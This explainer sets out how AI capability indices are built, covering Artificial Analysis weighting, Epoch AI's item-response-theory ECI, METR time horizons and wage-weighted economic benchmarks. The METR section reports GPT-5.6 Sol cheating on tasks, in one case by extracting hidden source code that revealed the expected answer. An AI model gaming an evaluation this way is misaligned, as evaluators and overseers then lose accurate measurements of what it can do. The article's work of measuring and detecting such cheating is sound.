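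Individual tasks differ widely in weight. Each physics problem counts for a quarter of a point on the index, and each HLE-Diamond question counts for a hundredth of a point. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra therefore equals four physics problems.

Scoring rules matter as much as weights. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If failures were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would pass only about 35% of the tasks. The best models score about 33%. Partial credit would give the same answers much higher scores and would probably narrow the gaps between leading models. In AA-Omniscience, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding made-up answers for 5%, so a model can raise its score by admitting that it doesn't know.

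AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which have no natural floor or ceiling, so they must be converted to a fixed scale before they are averaged. Raschka gives the conversion as (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top rating, 1812, which becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index. With this formula, 100 Elo points raise the index as much as 5 percentage points on FrontierCode, which has the same 15% weight. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of each Elo point, although the stated weight would still be 15%. Elo ratings can also shift when new models enter the comparison, so Artificial Analysis freezes the ratings it uses in official totals.

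### Why a new version breaks the series

The best score on the index has fallen twice in 2026 while models have improved. When version 4.0 came out in January, the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 63. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 then led version 5 with 58. These scores are on different scales because each new version changed the tests, the weights or both. In versions 4.2 and 4.3, for example, science and coding each counted for 20% of the index, compared with 25% now.

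Even small updates can move scores. The August figure comes from version 4.1.1, for which Artificial Analysis mainly replaced the AI models that grade answers. Scores rose slightly because the new graders were more reliable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Leaving out problems that the best models already solve makes it easier for users to tell those models apart. The full CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the other 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models can solve all 30 easier problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test, so removing those problems widens the gap from 6 points to 11.

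The main loss is comparison with earlier models. To continue the series, Artificial Analysis would have to run old models on the new tests. On 2 November, six days after version 5 came out, Raschka found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the firm's site. The gallery keeps scores from the two versions separate, while Globaia stopped using the index. More scores may follow, but old models cost money to run, and some are no longer available. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns about this problem. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026. Its leaderboards remain online but will get no new evaluations.

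The Open LLM Leaderboard had a similar break in 2024. Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models on the first version, but the benchmarks had become too easy, some models had probably seen the questions in training, and some answer keys contained errors. Hugging Face replaced all the tests, and some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. It archived the old results, so people could still compare older models with each other, but not with models tested only on the new version. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, according to burtenshaw's announcement on the company's site.

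For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis instead offers its Progress Index, which it estimates with item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model.

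## Estimating one capability scale from overlapping scores

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. It usually uses right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. When researchers apply it to AI, models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks often take the place of questions because many testers publish only a model's overall score.

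An estimated scale relies on two inferences: a benchmark on which strong models do badly must be hard, and a model that does well on hard benchmarks must be strong. Each inference depends on the other, so a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that together best fit all the scores. Unlike a weighted average, this method doesn't need someone to set weights or every model to take every test.

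The main advantage for tracking progress is that a new benchmark extends the series instead of breaking it, as a new version of an average does. Old benchmarks remain useful because their scores still help place older models on the scale. Epoch AI added some older ones to its collection because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise.

Ho and colleagues also left release dates and computing power out of the calculation, so their method did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found over time. In important earlier work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of many public models to a few underlying capabilities, but they assumed a relationship between those capabilities and the computing power used in training.

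An estimated scale is harder to check than an average because it comes from fitting several hundred quantities together. A model's value may also change when other models get new scores, even if its own scores stay the same.

### From capability to expected score

The ECI and the scale of Ho and colleagues use the same formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Both are in the same units, so C − D is the difference between them, which is negative when the benchmark's difficulty exceeds the model's capability. The slope, α, sets how strongly that difference affects the expected score. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into an expected score between 0% and 100%, so −2.2 becomes 10%, 0 becomes 50% and 2.2 becomes 90%. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score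 is therefore 50%, whatever the slope.

Ho and colleagues wanted a simple curve and assumed that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is much too hard or too easy, with smooth transitions between these ranges. Other curves also meet these assumptions and would put different distances between the same models.

Slopes differ because some benchmarks have tasks of more similar difficulty than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

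| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point adds about 2 percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to an ECI of 145, while WeirdML can separate models over a much wider range.

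### Comparing two models that share no test

Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability from a single score, if the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose that benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1 and that A's difficulty is set at 100. Three models have these scores:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
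| X | 20% | – | 86.1 |
| Y | 90% | 10% | 122.0 |
| Z | – | 60% | 148.0 |

X scores 20% on A. The natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.386, and dividing by 0.1 gives −13.9, so X is 13.9 units below A, at 86.1. Y scores 90% on A, which puts it 21.97 units above A, at 122.0. Y scores only 10% on B, so B is 21.97 units above Y, at 143.9. Z scores 60% on B, which puts it 4.05 units above B, at 148.0. Z is therefore 61.9 units ahead of X on the scale, although they have never taken the same test.

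The formula also gives expected scores for the two empty cells, 0.3% for X on B and 99% for Z on A. Testing both models on only A or only B would have shown that Z was better, but very little about how much better.

The distance between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 95% on A instead of 90%, Y, B and Z would all be 7.5 units higher, and X would not change. The shift is large because 90% is on the flat part of the curve. The same five-point increase in X's score, from 20% to 25%, would raise only X, by 2.9 units.

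The slopes matter just as much. If B's slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same scores would put B at 133.0 and Z at 135.0, which halves the distance between Y and Z.

Estimating a slope requires scores from at least two models of different capability. In data that Epoch AI published before revising its method in 2026, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%. Taken alone, these two results imply a slope of 0.32 and a difficulty of 146.6. If GPT-5 mini had scored 14%, they would imply a slope of 0.20 and a difficulty of 151.1. In practice, a reliable slope therefore needs scores from many models spread along the curve.

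### Fixing the zero point and the unit

Setting A's difficulty at 100 was arbitrary, because benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero point. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave each distance C − D, and so each expected score, unchanged. The scores can't determine the size of a unit either. If we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, X would be 27.7 units below A instead of 13.9, but multiplying by a slope of 0.05 would still give −1.386, and so the same expected score.

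The scale can even be multiplied by a negative number, which turns it upside down. Weaker models then get higher values and every slope becomes negative, but the expected scores stay the same. Requiring positive slopes rules this out.

Whoever builds the scale therefore has to fix two values. The models or benchmarks they choose for this are the scale's anchors. Ho and colleagues used one benchmark for both, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the older Claude 2.0 has 1.40, so the formula gives them expected WinoGrande scores of 93% and 80%.

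The ECI scale has no maximum. Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI chose these values to put the scores in a convenient range and may change them as new models and benchmarks arrive.

### The original fit by least squares

Ho and colleagues published their fit in November 2025. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. About four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The fit estimated one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, for a total of 255 quantities, or an average of about five scores per quantity.

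Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores. Capabilities and difficulties start at 0 and slopes at 1, and the calculation takes a few seconds. The researchers also added a penalty for extreme values, a technique called regularization. Without it, a model with perfect scores on every test would have no finite capability, because the S-curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

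The scale fit the scores fairly well. Expected scores explained an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Ho and colleagues had fitted the scale to these same scores, so predictions for new scores would probably be somewhat worse.

The hardest benchmarks had the least reliable estimates. If the best model scores 2% on a benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is 39 units above the model's capability with a slope of 0.1, but only half as far above with a slope of 0.2. A few scores near zero aren't enough to determine which slope is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit made these benchmarks look harder than they are. The difficulty estimates may fall as better models score on the steep part of the curve.

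The original error bars are also hard to interpret. They show how far a model's capability would have to move to increase the total error by 5%. A longer bar means a less precise estimate, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary, and the bar does not have any particular probability of containing the true value.

### The Bayesian revision

Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian method in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) give two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The formula for the expected score is unchanged, but the Bayesian fit finds a range of plausible values for each quantity, and how probable each one is, instead of the single best value that least squares finds.

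The new method needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, with this spread:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise level. When s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight anywhere on the curve, but in the Bayesian fit that miss is half a standard deviation at 50% and two and a half at 99%. This makes sense because, with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 55% takes 2 units of capability and going from 94% to 99% takes 18.

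The fit also estimates a noise level for each benchmark. If models' scores on a benchmark often differ from what their other results suggest, its estimated noise level rises and it has less influence on the ECI. This is sensible if the test is unreliable, but scores can also depart from the pattern because a benchmark measures a skill that the others miss. On GeoBench, which tests how well models work with images, Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. The fit cannot distinguish an unusual skill from a noisy test, so it may give too little weight to a benchmark that measures such a skill.

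A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before the fit uses any scores. Epoch AI sets its priors on a raw scale that it later converts to ECI points.

| Quantity | Prior | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and difficulty | Every value from −50 to 50 is equally likely | The scores decide almost everything |
| Slope | Always positive, and spread around a typical value | Stronger models always have higher expected scores |
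| Noise level | Probably near 0.1, and always below 0.5 | The beta distribution always has a valid shape |

The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, meaning that the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much these quantities usually vary. A benchmark's estimated slope depends mostly on its own scores if it has many, but is closer to the typical slope if it has only a few. This helps prevent extreme estimates for new benchmarks.

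Epoch AI now also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization to qualify for the index, whereas Ho and colleagues accepted any four scores. Results near 100% set a lower limit on a model's estimated capability but almost no upper limit, and results near zero do the opposite. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. Under this rule, the index needs a steady supply of hard tests to include the best new models.

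The beta distribution does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticised the index for depending on this choice.

Such a dependence can arise when a model answers every question on a benchmark correctly. Suppose the benchmark has a noise level of 0.1 and the fit compares an expected score of 99% with one of 90%. Recording the perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the evidence for 99% about 145 times stronger, even though the model's answers are the same. The rule also records a perfect score as 99.9% whether the benchmark has 30 questions or 3,000, although a perfect score on 3,000 is much stronger evidence of high capability.

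### Intervals and anchors

The Bayesian calculation normally produces 4,000 sets of values. Each set contains a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Sets that agree better with the scores and priors appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability across the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

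Many of the quantities rise and fall together, as Y, B and Z did in the example. Epoch AI therefore does a short pilot run before the main one to measure these correlations. Each of its four parallel runs then needs to produce only 1,000 sets instead of about 12,000, and the results do not change.

In every set, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale until Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. The two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty at all. Two invented sets show what happens to a third model:

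| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | Third model, raw | Third model, ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 174 |
| Set 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 170 |

In the first set, the third model is 2.2 times as far from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so its ECI is 130 + 2.2 × 20 = 174. In the second, its raw value is higher, but it is only 2 times as far from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, so its ECI falls to 170. The anchors' raw values are as uncertain as those of any similar model, but their uncertainty becomes part of every other model's interval.

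We can also use the sets to compare two models directly by counting how often one is ahead of the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap would be less informative, because estimates for models scored on the same tests tend to rise and fall together from one set to the next. One model can therefore be ahead in nearly every set even if the intervals overlap.

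These probabilities depend on the S-curve and the single scale being correct, and they do not account for the possibility that a different collection of benchmarks would favour the other model.

The revision moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. This is small compared with the uncertainty Epoch AI had reported under the old method, which gave 90% intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

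### How splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in using one average score per benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately makes it count twice, even though the models have answered no new questions.

Suppose a model scores 50% on benchmark A, with a difficulty of 100, and 50% on benchmark B, with a difficulty of 110, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The first score suggests a capability of 100 and the second suggests 110, so least squares gives an estimate of 105. If we replace B with two benchmarks that have its difficulty and slope, and the model scores 50% on each, the estimate rises to 106.9.

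The Bayesian method still uses benchmark averages, but it can correct for part of the problem. If scores strayed from the pattern only because of luck with particular questions, each half of a split benchmark would be noisier than the whole, and the two halves together would count about as much as the original. But some models do better than expected because they are especially good at the kind of task a benchmark contains. That advantage appears in both halves, so the fit counts it twice.

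Including several tests of similar skills has much the same effect as splitting one benchmark into parts, and Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The mix of benchmarks therefore partly acts as a set of weights, but it is harder for readers to see or dispute than the stated weights in an average. The number of questions in a benchmark has no direct effect, because each benchmark enters the original fit as one score per model, whether it has about 16,000 questions, as MMLU does, or a few dozen.

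Fitting the scale to individual answers would solve the problem, because dividing the questions into different groups would not change the data. Ho and colleagues recommend this for future work, but used averages because individual answers are missing for many benchmarks. They also suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they trust most, which would bring back some of the human judgement the method otherwise avoids.

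### The Progress Index and company versions

Artificial Analysis released version 1 of its Progress Index, the scale it uses for comparisons over time, on 27 October 2026. Its Intelligence Index can't be used this way because scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 for the model in September, but it scored 57 in version 5.

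Item response theory can avoid such a break because it estimates a separate difficulty for each new test. If models that scored 60% on the old tests score only 40% on a new one, the new test gets a higher difficulty estimate and the models' capability estimates stay roughly the same. This works only if enough models have taken both the old and new tests. Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations, so it is well placed to test the same models on both. It could also use individual answers, which would avoid the splitting problem.

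Anthropic also modified Epoch AI's code for internal use and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect those private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the published ECI.

OpenAI has a version too, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) lists with lines of code and numbers of experiments as a measure of what the company's research produces. The version also appears in the safety documentation for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

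Outside the AI companies, Zhu applied a similar method to 4,605 benchmark scores for the price study. An estimated scale suits this kind of work because it gives each model one quality value even if the models were tested on different benchmarks.

### The latest ECI values

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

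Astra's value has risen three points since its release. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The new method may explain some of the rise, and new benchmark results the rest. ECI values are therefore best compared within a single release of the index, since a few points can separate the leading models.

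The score gap produced by a five-point lead depends on the test. On WeirdML, the difficulty and slope given above imply expected scores of 87% for Astra and 91% for Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI, both would score above 99%, less than half a percentage point apart. A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 171.5, halfway between the two models, would separate them by 26 percentage points, with 37% for Astra and 63% for Fable 5.2.

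OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the ECI scale does not show how many more points a model would need to meet it.

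## Tying the scale to human working time or economic value

An ECI of 174 means little to anyone who doesn't know which models scored 130 and 150, so some researchers prefer a unit from outside the tests. A manager who has never heard of the benchmarks can understand a claim that a model can do tasks that take a programmer a week, or work that employers pay $600 billion a year for. Such claims are also much easier than an ECI score to compare with what happens in real workplaces.

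The idea is older than language models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR ties its scale to human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

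Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works in practice. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs each model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

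The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A higher a means a more capable model, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the logarithm of time because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. With the logarithm, each doubling in length has the same effect. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

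For an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the curve gives these results:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 16 hours | 15% |

The model's 50% horizon is 2 hours 8 minutes, but its 80% horizon is a fifth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

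A model can consistently succeed on some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

METR's curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it rather than on how well AI models do.

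### The latest values and the top of the range

The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

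Long tasks were still scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The shortage made the horizons of the best models very uncertain, because a model that fails few tasks provides little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

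In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The same month, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) detected and counted these attempts.

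On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

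Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

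### How good a unit is human time?

A model's time horizon depends on which people are timed on the tasks. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project would often be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The human timing data are also incomplete. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR relied on an expert's value. Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, which makes hard tasks look shorter if slow workers tend to give up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times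 as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Errors in the task times would distort the growth rate only if they differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

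Human time also has to track how difficult tasks are for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting difficulty as a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, against the logarithm of time. They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line, which is good evidence that the flat stretch is real.

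Most of the tasks involve software, where answers are easy to check automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to self-driving, general computer use and other areas, using less robust data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A claim of "a one-week horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

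### Growth curves that fit equally well

METR's estimates do not settle whether growth will continue at the same rate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data, which then ran up to GPT-5.2. All four fit about equally well, but they led to very different forecasts for the 50% horizon:

| Growth curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
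|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with accelerating growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the steady exponential or a slightly faster power law. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, although all the smooth curves fit poorly around 2024, where the trend bends.

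Later results don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months, as they do on Moss's steady curve, the leading model would have a horizon of about 27 hours ten months later, with a range of 14 to 61 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, is above the central value but well within that range. METR had also changed the tasks by then.

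The 80% horizon is even less certain because it depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For one leading model of late 2025, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR also calculated 80% horizons for tasks picked at random, and they were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's 5-minute figure was so low because Moss treated rough guesses of human time as measurements, which makes tasks of the same length seem to differ more in difficulty than they do.

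### Converting estimated capability into hours

Ho and colleagues linked the two approaches by comparing their capability estimates with METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both values and keeping the rest to check the fit:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. This is between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, the formula gives just under 4 minutes.

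The combined scale predicts METR's results better than a typical single benchmark does. Its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

The formula also converts the frontier's rate of progress into a doubling time for the horizon. The frontier rose by 0.55 capability units a year, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months. The 95% interval for the frontier's growth, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. A model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

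The conversion also seems to work for a model that was not used to fit it. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 169 is 19 points above GPT-5's. Converting those points back to the original units and applying the formula gives a horizon of 33 to 57 hours, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. The reported horizon of a work week falls inside that range. This is only a rough check because Epoch AI has changed its fitting method and data since 2025.

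*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar fit to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. This prediction is harder to check because METR's estimates became unreliable at 16 hours.

Horizons based on real work are much shorter than those converted from the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the converted horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those for tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for tasks inside Google. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By comparison, with the slope in the invented example, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks.

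Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Epoch AI saw the same pattern when it tested leading models on its own work. The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and fell short on those that needed broader judgement, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

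Naam discusses the counterargument that some real tasks may also be impossible for the agent. If 15% of tasks depend on information that the agent can't get, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will be very short. Even so, an OpenAI manager would learn more from the 46% than from a converted horizon. The conversion is useful for restating an ECI value in METR's units, but the result still describes METR's tasks rather than ordinary office work.

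### Choosing tasks by their economic importance

Another way to connect an index to the outside world is to choose tasks that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in those sectors that account for a large share of wages, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

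In the first results, from 2025, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video and game development, along with the files the freelancers delivered and the prices they charged. Half the projects had taken more than 11 hours. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

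Both benchmarks measured paid work in the same autumn, but GDPval gave a result of nearly 50% and the other gave 2.5%. GDPval's tasks are shorter, come with detailed instructions and mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides. The freelance projects are longer, and many require 3D models, animation or sound, which the agents of 2025 struggled with. Benchmarks limited to economically valuable work can still use very different tasks.

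Weighting projects by price can also change the result within a single benchmark. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index earned less than $2,000 of the roughly $144,000 on offer. That is under 1.4%, a smaller share than its share of projects completed, because those projects were cheaper than average. GDPval used wages to choose its occupations but has the same number of tasks for each, so its main score counts a small occupation as much as a large one.

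### Weights from wage bills

An index can instead weight each occupation by its wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Official statistics provide both figures for most occupations. The index can then divide each wage bill among the occupation's tasks, using surveys of how people spend their working time.

Suppose one group of occupations has 4 million workers who earn $150,000 each, for a wage bill of $600 billion. Another has 10 million workers who earn $40,000 each, for a wage bill of $400 billion. A model scores 80 on tasks from the first group and 30 on tasks from the second:

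wage-bill index = (600 × 80 + 400 × 30) / 1,000 = 60

The unweighted average is 55, and the average weighted by number of workers is 44. If each score is the share of a group's work that the model can do, measured by pay, an index of 60 means the model can do work that accounts for $600 billion of the $1,000 billion employers now pay.

Economic theory gives some support for these weights. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in a competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of spending. This result may not hold for an AI that can do most of the work in an occupation, because that would be a large change.

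One objection is that the tasks in a job depend on one another, so their values don't simply add up. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job about 60% of the time. In 1993, Michael Kremer built an economic theory around this problem and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

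The same index value can also describe very different situations. A model with a score of 60 might be able to do all the work in jobs that account for 60% of wages, or 60% of the work in every job. In the first case, employers could run those jobs without people. In the second, people must still do the remaining 40% of every job, so output per worker can rise to at most 2.5 times its old level.

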